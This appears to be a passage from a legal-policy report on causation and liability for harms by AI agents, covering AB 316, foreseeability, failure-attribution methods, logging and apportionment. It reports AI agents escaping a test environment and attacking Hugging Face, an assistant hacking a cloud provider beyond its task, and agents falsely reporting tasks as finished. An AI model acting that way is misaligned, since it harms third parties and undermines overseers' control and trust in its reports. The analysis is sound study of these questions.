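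Air Canada tried an argument of this kind. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts that the airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The tribunal treated wrong information from a chatbot the same as wrong information from an ordinary web page.

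An agent's act could instead count as something like a natural event, such as the breeze. Hart and Honoré thought that a natural event breaks the chain only if it is an extraordinary coincidence. For example, the chain breaks if A knocks B to the ground and, at that moment, a tree falls for reasons unrelated to A and kills B. An agent's mistake is rarely a coincidence in this sense, because the companies supplied the model, the instructions and the tools that produced it.

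The risk rule usually gives the same answer. If releasing an agent whose next step nobody can predict is careless, it is careless because that step may be harmful. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* did not have to know which boat the boys would take. But the rule assumes that someone was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will hurt third parties. Then the agent's act may not break the chain, but the patient still has nobody at fault to sue.

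### How precisely must a company foresee the harm?

Companies can also argue that a particular act by an agent was unforeseeable. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how specifically the events are described. Almost anyone would foresee a wrong dose, but few people would foresee that a model would copy a mistyped dose on the same day that a checking service used old data, the dose cap was off and a clinician stopped reading.

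Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went to explore it, and a lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning the younger boy. He won because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

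*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) is hard to reconcile with this. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the cover reacted in the heat, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty. He lost because nobody had known that the cover could cause an eruption. He should have won if the right description of the harm was "burns from hot liquid". The third *Restatement* accepts that no rule can fix how general the description should be.

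One useful guide is what the missing precaution would have protected people from. A cap protects patients from high doses, so an overdose falls within the risk of omitting it, even if the agent chose the dose in a bizarre way. The missing cap would not make the deployer liable if the agent emailed the patient's records to a stranger.

The same approach works for Alice's assistant, which hacked a cloud provider to book her a class. Suppose the developer never tested whether the assistant would obey an instruction to ask before taking high-impact actions. The hack was a high-impact action taken without asking, so the harm is the kind that test was meant to prevent, even if nobody thought of hacking in particular. The approach is less helpful when the complaint is just that the developer should have done more testing, because more testing might have revealed almost anything.

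A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of other ships damaged in the same Sydney fire showed that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known of a small risk that the oil would burn. They won because the risk, though small, was easy to avoid and there was no good reason to run it. Similarly, if a developer knows that its model produces a dangerous dose once in a million prescriptions, and a cheap fix is available, the low odds do little to excuse leaving the fault in place.

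### What California's AB 316 removes

Under California's AB 316, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that another person or company was at fault.

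In the dosing case, the deployer could make some arguments but not others:

| The deployer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the dose by itself, so we are not responsible | Barred |
| The patient would have taken the same overdose even with the cap on | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected harm of this kind | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
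| The clinician should have read the prescription | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the barred argument. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done. According to the California Legislature, the Senate added the clause on permitted evidence on 2 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Baker Botts notes.

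That amendment made the law narrower than some legislators had intended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes an earlier analysis, which said that defendants might argue an AI system had "acted unforeseeably" and that the bill was meant to prevent this. The final text lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A judge will therefore have to separate the argument that the agent acted autonomously, which is barred, from the argument that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which is allowed. A company will often use the same evidence for both. A sensible reading is that autonomy alone is no excuse, but a company can still defend itself by showing that the harm was outside the risks that made its conduct careless.

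The law does not make a claim easier to prove, and it may not cover every party. For example, if the dose-checking provider runs an ordinary database and has not developed, modified or used any AI, it could still argue that the agent's autonomous act was a superseding cause. A court would probably reject that argument if the provider sold its service for checking an agent's prescriptions.

### Treating the agent as evidence about people

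Some scholars think the law needs more than a ban on one defence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent named CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, the user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can point out that its system has many lawful uses.

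One proposed solution is for a court to examine an agent's behaviour as if the agent had some of the qualities of a responsible person, but only to learn about the people behind it, and without making it a legal person. The court would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then add these features to a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use the graph to trace culpability and divide it among the developers, deployers and users.

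In the dosing case, the safety design points directly to the deployer, which switched off the cap. The interaction log might also show that the agent recognised 50 milligrams as unusual but continued because its instructions were to clear the queue. That would be valuable evidence against whoever wrote those instructions.

But a court could use all of this in an ordinary negligence case, so the fiction may not add much. It could also mislead, because an agent's foresight is not evidence of its user's. Alice's assistant recognised that its hack was a high-impact action, but Alice was asleep. A graph of the participants has the same weakness as a structural model, because the result depends on what people include. The graph also does not establish when a later act should relieve an earlier party of responsibility, so the court would still need one of the two rules.

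### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 may soon test these arguments. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on those models got out of a testing environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. KQED reports that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

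California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards that its public models have, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The argument closely resembles the one in *Dorset Yacht*, with engineers in place of the officers. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

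The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. How much these incidents prove about foreseeability depends on when OpenAI learned of them. An escape it knew about in June would be strong evidence that it should have expected another in July. An escape it discovered in September could not show what it knew in July, although it might show that its monitoring was poor. The alleged signs in the weeks before the attack may therefore matter more than the total number of incidents.

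According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company added that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. If OpenAI took the same precautions as its competitors, it could more easily argue that it was not careless. But its reply makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could hardly have missed a problem that every lab knew about.

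About 700 agents took part, so the attack might have gone ahead with 699. If we apply the but-for test to each agent separately, perhaps none of them caused it. This should not help OpenAI, because the test applies to its own conduct, and there would have been no attack if it had kept the whole group inside the testing environment. The number of agents would matter much more if 700 different companies had each run one. Each company could say that its agent made no difference, as could each person pushing the bus in *Arch*.

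The case may not settle the question for negligence law, because California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (interference with rights the public shares). It wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. A court could decide that OpenAI misled the public about its testing without considering whether the agents' acts broke a causal chain. The nuisance claim is more likely to raise that issue. A public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. By early December, neither case had produced a reported ruling on causation.

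### Whom people see as the cause

Hart and Honoré based their rule on how people ordinarily talk about causes, and American juries often decide whether a harm was foreseeable, so it matters how people judge an AI agent's part in a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone's bank account is hacked, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

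| Study | People recruited | Story | Average causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | User asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | AI 80, user 42 |
| 2 | 159 | User tells the AI to hack | User 82, AI 62 |
| | | AI chooses hacking | AI 80, user 51 |
| | | AI chooses the goal and the hacking | AI 78, user 48 |
| 3 | 160 | AI tells a human to hack | Human 83, AI 57 |
| | | AI asks a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | Human over 90, AI under 30 |
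| 4 | 160 | User tells the AI to hack, and its developer had ignored test results | Developer 78, AI 54, user slightly above the developer |
| 5 | 160 | AI chooses hacking, but the story splits it into a language model and an agentic tool | Tool 78, language model 69, user 25 |

The differences in the first two studies are fairly large. In study 1, the average gap between the two causal ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap. In study 2, this ratio ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

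Participants seem to have cared most about who chose to hack. When the AI made that choice, they rated it as more of a cause than the user, and letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. This looks a lot like Hart and Honoré's rule applied to a machine. But when one party told the other to hack, participants rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it.

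The ratings also depended on how the story described the system. Adding a careless developer reduced the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Splitting the AI into two components cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. If jurors reacted this way, the clinic's lawyer would want to describe the agent as a model, a checking service and a missing cap, while a lawyer suing the clinic would want to describe it as a single piece of software.

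The experiments are only weak evidence about juries. Participants worked alone from short stories in which nobody disputed the facts, whereas jurors hear competing evidence, receive instructions on the law and discuss their verdict. Jurors also cannot order an AI system to pay, so it is unclear what they would do with the responsibility participants assigned to it. English judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury. All the stories were about bank fraud, and none had a user who approved a harmful step without reading it.

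The write-up also has some errors. The group sizes for study 2 add up to 162, three more than the number of people recruited. The results paragraph for study 4 repeats the one for study 5, which makes the findings about the developer harder to check.

The results still suggest a limit to AB 316. A company cannot plead that its agent acted autonomously, but when it presents evidence about foreseeability, it can show jurors every step the agent chose. Some jurors may then blame the agent without any lawyer asking them to.

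## Can investigators find the component that caused the harm?

A court can see every step an agent chose and still not know which ones contributed to the harm. In the dosing case, we assumed that a working cap or a current dose check would have stopped the prescription, but a real patient would have to prove that.

To find the component that caused the harm, investigators need a record of what happened and a justified claim about what would have happened if a component had behaved differently. Even a perfect interaction log provides only the record. It can show that the dose checker approved a dose of 50 milligrams at 9:02, but it can't show that the agent would have stopped if the checker had rejected the dose, because that didn't happen.

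### Reading the interaction log

The method that takes the least work is to have an engineer or another language model read the log and identify the step that went wrong. A model can read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in half and keep the half that seems to contain the error.

A more careful approach is to trace how information moved between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to graph which steps relied on which earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table, step 16 compared the rankings, and step 19 answered five instead of six. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but step 16 had used the film below it, so the error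 was in the comparison. In the dosing case, the same method could show whether a tool supplied a wrong dose or a model misread a correct one.

However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators cannot tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. Perhaps every overdose happened on a day when the agent had a long queue. The queue may have made the model less likely to question a dose, or busy days may have more prescriptions of every kind. To find out, investigators have to shorten the queue and run the agent again.

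### Changing one step and rerunning the system

A rerun turns the but-for test into an experiment. To test the tool provider's lapse, investigators would:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the dose checker replied, including everything the agent had read.
2. Replace the checker's reply with the one that current data would have produced.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times, and run the same number of continuations with the original reply.
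5. Compare how often an overdose follows.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes that investigators can make at a step: let the agent decide again, force a different decision, replace a tool's answer, edit what the agent had read, or swap in another model from that point on. Replacing a tool's answer tests for a lapse by the tool provider, while swapping the model is closer to a test for one by the developer.

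Reruns miss the same causes that the but-for test misses. In the two-source variant, correcting one tool would never prevent the overdose, however many times investigators reran the agent.

An early step can seem important even if it was irrelevant, because when the agent redoes its decision at step 3, it also redoes every later decision. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome. This finds the last chance to prevent the harm, which helps an engineer. It would be a poor rule for a court, because the clinic's later chance to catch the error does not by itself excuse the developer.

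Restoring the exact state is also difficult. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), only 80 of 111 recorded runs by coding agents replayed exactly. The others printed values that change with each run, such as random tokens.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An expert who checked only whether the copies matched one another would have missed this. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once they included it, every copy matched the original. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final result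 of the task never changed, so it shows that replays can differ from the original run, but not that this leads to wrong verdicts.

The language model is another source of variation. Shah notes that a model on a provider's servers can answer the same input differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences depend on how the servers group requests. A model run alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can reproduce its answers exactly, which makes open-weight models easier to investigate.

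Investigators cannot repeat some steps, such as sending a hundred test orders for an overdose to a real pharmacy. They need simulated tools instead, and the parties can then argue about whether the simulation was realistic.

### Why one rerun proves little

If investigators correct the dose checker, rerun the agent once and see no overdose, the correction may have worked or the agent may have avoided the overdose by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often failed runs can succeed by chance when repeated. They collected 62 runs in which agents had failed at tasks in a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds. They restarted each run from a random step and repeated the agent's original action. 27.7% of the reruns succeeded, even though nothing had been corrected.

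Methods that look for any successful repair can identify the wrong step, because a rerun may succeed by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026), which draws on Halpern and Pearl's work, counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If every rerun had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, at least one of five would succeed about 80% of the time, even if the step had nothing to do with the failure.

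Canale and Soulis correct for luck by running five continuations with the proposed change and five with the original action, then subtracting the second success rate from the first. In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. A better email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, against one of five with the original email, an improvement of 80 percentage points. One AI model instead identified a refund at step 42 as the cause. None of the continuations with the refund it proposed succeeded, but three of five did with the original refund, probably because the agent then wrote a better email by itself. Without running continuations from the original refund, investigators would not have seen that the proposed change made the outcome worse.

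### From a hundred runs to one patient

Suppose that in the dosing case, the agent now sometimes skips the dose checker, and the model sometimes detects a strange dose without help. The cap is still off, and the clinician still approves without reading. Investigators run the system 100 times with the stale dose check, and an overdose follows 90 times. With a current check, an overdose follows 30 times.

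The stale data therefore raise the risk of an overdose from about 30% to about 90%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 83% to 94% with the stale check and from 22% to 40% with the current one. With ten runs of each, the same proportions would give intervals wide enough to overlap slightly.

The patient has to prove something different, namely that the stale data made the difference to an overdose that actually happened. If a current check never causes an overdose that the stale one would have avoided, then 30 of the 90 overdoses would have happened anyway. The probability that the stale data made the difference is:

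(90 − 30) / 90 ≈ 67%

That assumption could be wrong. A current checker might raise so many flags that the model starts to ignore them and lets through a dose it would otherwise have questioned. This could explain at most 10 of the 30 overdoses with the current check, because only 10 runs with the stale check ended safely. In that case, the other 20 would have happened with either check, so the stale data would have made the difference in 70 of the 90 overdoses with the stale check, or 78%. Based on the runs alone, the probability is between 67% and 78%.

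Both figures are above 50%, so the patient would meet the balance of probabilities if the court accepted the simulation. The risk has also tripled, which satisfies the "doubles the risk" test English courts have sometimes used. But if the current check had led to 50 overdoses instead of 30, the range would be 44% to 56%, and the result would depend on an assumption that reruns could not confirm.

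The 67% figure applies to this patient only until investigators read the interaction log, which could change the answer completely. For example, the agent might skip the checker in 30 of every 100 runs, with an overdose every time, and consult it in the other 70. With stale data, 60 of those 70 runs end in an overdose and the model itself catches the error in the other 10. With current data, none of the 70 do. The totals are still 90 overdoses with stale data and 30 with current data. If the log shows that the agent consulted the checker before this patient's overdose, the stale data made the difference. If it shows that the agent skipped the checker, the stale data made no difference, and the tool provider should win even though its carelessness tripled the risk.

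### Estimating what would have happened in a causal model

A rerun draws new random numbers, so it shows what happens in similar cases. With a structural causal model, investigators can try to keep the random factors as they were in the original case. They represent chance as hidden variables, work out which values fit what happened, change one decision, and recalculate the outcome with those values.

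Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, analyzed a simulated case in which a clinician and an AI system failed to treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. About 46% of the effect of this change came through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and the rest through changes in the patient's condition.

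The estimate is more specific than a rerun but depends more on assumptions. As Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge, several causal models can fit the same observations yet imply different answers about what would have happened. They choose between these models by assuming, roughly, that chance always shifts outcomes in a consistent direction. In the dosing example, an assumption of this kind would select 67% from the range 67% to 78%. They also had a simulator of the patient, but nobody has equations that reliable for a real patient or for a large language model reading a medical record.

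### How accurate are automated methods?

Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the field's first widely used benchmark, built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each of 184 failures, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

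Later benchmarks establish the right answer differently. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserting an error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 220 failures with complete logs and working copies of the systems, so that a method can rerun the systems as well as read the logs. *CatchBench* (2026) tests how well language models find the decisive step from shortened logs.

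| Benchmark | Method or model | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best methods at the time | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark | Reading and rerunning | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| CatchBench | GPT-5.5 | Not measured here | 45.2% |

The 80.3% is impressive but probably overstates how well the method works. The language model behind that result found the right step in 69.7% of the same cases just by reading the log once, but in only 17.9% of cases in the original Who&When. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a related pattern in another collection of failures, where a simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but lost to it on natural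 ones. A court should therefore give more weight to a method's record on natural failures.

The position of the labeled error can also inflate scores. In customer-service tests in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Most of the agents had stopped before finishing the task, and the labels marked the error at the step where they stopped. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures.

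Human experts do not agree on which steps to blame either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some disagreements were about the right way to do the task, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code, which a lawyer would treat as a question of breach rather than causation.

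The larger problem for a court is that these benchmarks usually identify only one component as responsible. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, which in the dosing case would probably be the model copying the wrong dose. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and failed, which points towards the cap or the clinician. The law counts all four lapses as causes, so a method could score 100% under either definition and still leave out three of the four parties.

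Canale and Soulis come closer to the legal question by scoring each diagnosis on whether the correction it proposes works. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. But a repair can work without correcting anyone's carelessness, for instance if it only makes the agent open a document it had skipped. *TrajAudit* (2026) adds that a successful repair supports the view that a step was on a causal path to the failure, but does not prove that it was the only cause. For now, these tools are more useful for choosing which steps to rerun than as evidence of who caused the harm.

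### What remains hidden

Many logs record each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system from their own logs, one method's accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%.

The apparent source of information also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models were given identical false statements, presented either as their own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from elsewhere. A log that records "50 milligrams" but not how the application labelled that figure may therefore leave out the reason the model accepted it.

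Model updates can make a rerun impossible. If the developer replaces its model a month after the overdose, tests on the new model are weak evidence of how the old one behaved. When the weights are proprietary, only the developer, a possible defendant, can run the old version. The patient would need a court order to preserve that version, and preferably a neutral expert to run the tests.

The records may also belong to several companies. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, gives the example of one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. The deployer may not know that the third agent took part. Combining the logs can be difficult because computers' clocks differ. If the dose checker's log places an update at 9:02:01 and the agent's log places its query at 9:02:02, a two-second clock error could mean that the query came first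 and the agent received the old data. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* warns that the order of events becomes contentious when an agent relies on several sources.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reflect the computation that produced the action. A model might write that it accepted 50 milligrams because the dose matched the record, although it would have stopped if the dose checker had objected. Investigators can test the explanation by changing the checker's reply while keeping the record the same.

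Investigators also need to check an agent's account of its own actions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In several cases, the agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. So a pharmacy's record of the prescription it received is better evidence than an agent's message that it sent the right one.

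### Provenance records and mandatory traceability

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, so that investigators could connect "Agent C" in the log to a company. Some of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, has published conventions for recording agents' decisions and tool calls.

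Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and want records that let people calculate responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as:

probability of harm given what happened − probability of harm without that party's relevant decisions

For the stale dose check in the 100-run example, the contribution is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution, provided it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They accept that nobody can observe the contribution directly and that people would have to estimate it from logs, permissions and reruns.

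They also want every party with a real and foreseeable contribution to be held responsible. But their formula is a version of the but-for test, so it would clear both tool providers in the two-source variant, even if perfect records revealed both errors.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for researchers that would also suit expert witnesses. Under this standard, anyone who blames an earlier event for an agent's failure should test that claim by changing the event in a restored run, or use a method already validated against such experiments. They should also report how closely an unaltered restored run matches the original. A tool provider's lawyer could then question the replay itself, instead of choosing between two experts who read the same log differently.

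Privacy is a serious objection to keeping everything. A full log of the dosing case would contain the patient's medical history, and if four companies held copies, an attacker would have four places to steal it from. As a compromise, the clinic could keep the medical details while the suppliers keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record and a secret key. If someone later altered the clinic's copy, the fingerprints would no longer match. But if the clinic's copy were lost, nobody could rebuild it from the fingerprints.

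Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, or roughly 60 kilobytes. At that length, logs of ten million prescriptions would take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Storing everything the model read at every step could multiply this by about thirty, which a large company could still manage. Keeping old models available, saving the state of every connected tool, and paying investigators would cost more. The three experts whom In and colleagues hired each needed about half an hour for a typical longer run. It would make sense to log every prescription but save full states only for high-risk steps, such as a large change in dose.

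### When a party kept poor logs

A court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an English case about hearing loss, an employer should have measured the noise on its ships but didn't. The Court of Appeal did not let the employer benefit from the lack of measurements, and judged the worker's evidence generously. A deployer that should have logged its agent's tool calls but didn't would be in a similar position.

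Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that a lost electronic record was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. The duty to preserve records generally begins when a party can anticipate a lawsuit, so a deployer that routinely deletes its logs after a week, before anyone has complained, may avoid this presumption. That is a good reason to set retention periods by law. Unlike the US presumption, the one in the EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to defendants that fail to disclose evidence, does not depend on bad intent.

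How strongly a missing log counts as evidence depends on why logs go missing. Suppose a company deletes half of the logs that would harm it and accidentally loses 5% of the others. If the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, there is a 91% chance that a missing log would have harmed the company. If the company loses both kinds equally often, a missing log is not evidence about this overdose, and holding it against the company serves only to make the company keep better records.

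The inference should also apply only to the party responsible for the missing record. If a deployer loses the log that would have shown which of two tools supplied a dose, the loss is not evidence against either tool provider. If the deployer is bankrupt, the inference against it may be strong but of little use to the patient, because it does not extend to the tool providers, who can pay.

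## How a loss is divided among several causes

When a liable party is bankrupt, someone else has to bear its part of the loss. In the dosing case, that could be the patient or the other three parties, depending on how the law divides the €100,000.

Courts first check whether the harm is divisible, meaning that the evidence shows how much of it each party caused. Suppose one tool's error makes an agent overpay a supplier by €7,000, and another tool's error makes it overpay a different supplier by €3,000. Each tool provider owes only for the overpayment it caused. Under the third *Restatement*, damages are indivisible when there is no reasonable basis for working out what each party separately caused. The kidney damage from the overdose is indivisible, because nobody can tell how much of it came from the out-of-date dose checker.

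Sometimes a court can separate one party's share of the loss but not the others'. Suppose a hospital treats the overdose carelessly and adds €30,000 of damage. The hospital did not cause the original €100,000 of damage, so it owes nothing towards that sum. The four original parties may also be liable for the extra €30,000, since the patient would not have needed treatment without the overdose.

### When one party cannot pay

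Suppose a court holds all four parties liable for the overdose and assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 40% to the deployer, 10% to the tool provider and 30% to the clinic, but the deployer is insolvent.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the patient cannot recover the insolvent deployer's €40,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole loss from any one of the solvent parties. Under pro rata reallocation, the solvent parties cover the missing share in proportion to their own. The developer's 20% is a third of their combined 60%, so it pays a third of the whole loss.

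| Rule | Developer pays | Tool provider pays | Clinic pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €20,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, if the patient pursues only the clinic | €0 at first | €0 at first | €100,000 at first | €100,000 |
| Pro rata reallocation | €33,333 | €16,667 | €50,000 | €100,000 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a California case that used reallocation, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). One wrongdoer, with a 50% share, was insolvent, and the other two had shares of 10% and 40%. The court raised those two shares to 20% and 80%, which kept the ratio between them, and refused to split the insolvent wrongdoer's share equally.

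There would have been no overdose if the tool provider's data had been current. Its 10% share is its responsibility relative to that of the other careless parties, and does not mean that it caused a tenth of the injury. Under joint and several liability, it might therefore have to pay €100,000, although this can seem harsh for a party with only 10% of the responsibility.

Many American states compromise by imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant whose share reaches a threshold, often about half. With a threshold of 51%, none of our four parties would qualify, and the patient would recover €60,000. If one company had both trained the model and built the application, its combined share would be 60% and it would be liable for the whole loss. The result would depend on how the industry is organised, even though the safeguards and the lapses were the same.

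Employment can have a similar effect. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares because the employer was vicariously liable, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. The deployer of an AI agent doesn't have the agent's share added to its own, because an AI agent cannot have a share of legal fault.

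### How courts set the shares

A party that pays more than its share can recover part of the money from others liable for the same harm, which is called contribution. If the clinic pays €100,000 and the deployer is insolvent, the clinic can recover only the developer's €20,000 and the tool provider's €10,000, so it bears €70,000. Joint and several liability therefore protects the patient from the deployer's insolvency by moving that risk to whichever party the patient pursues, unless the court divides the deployer's unpaid share among the other liable parties.

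In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a person who is liable for damage recover a contribution from others liable for the "same damage". The court sets the amount it finds just and equitable, given each person's responsibility for the damage. It can excuse someone from contributing or make them reimburse the whole loss. This discretion also seems wide enough to spread the deployer's €40,000 among the solvent parties.

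The Act applies only to people who are liable to the victim. If the developer of a general-purpose model owed the patient no duty of care, the clinic could not claim contribution from the developer, however careless the developer was. If the other three split the whole loss in the same proportions, the deployer would bear €50,000, the clinic €37,500 and the tool provider €12,500.

A contract may also limit or prevent a contribution claim, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*. In our earlier example, the developer capped its liability to the deployer at €5,000. If the deployer were solvent and paid the patient, it might recover only €5,000 from the developer. The clinic never agreed to that cap, so it could still claim €20,000.

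American courts consider similar factors when they divide responsibility. Section 8 of the third *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment lists the nature of each person's risky conduct, including what they knew and intended, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The deployer's 40% makes sense on the first factor, because it deliberately disabled a safeguard, while the tool provider only let its data become outdated. The second factor distinguishes less between them, since the overdose depended on the conduct of both.

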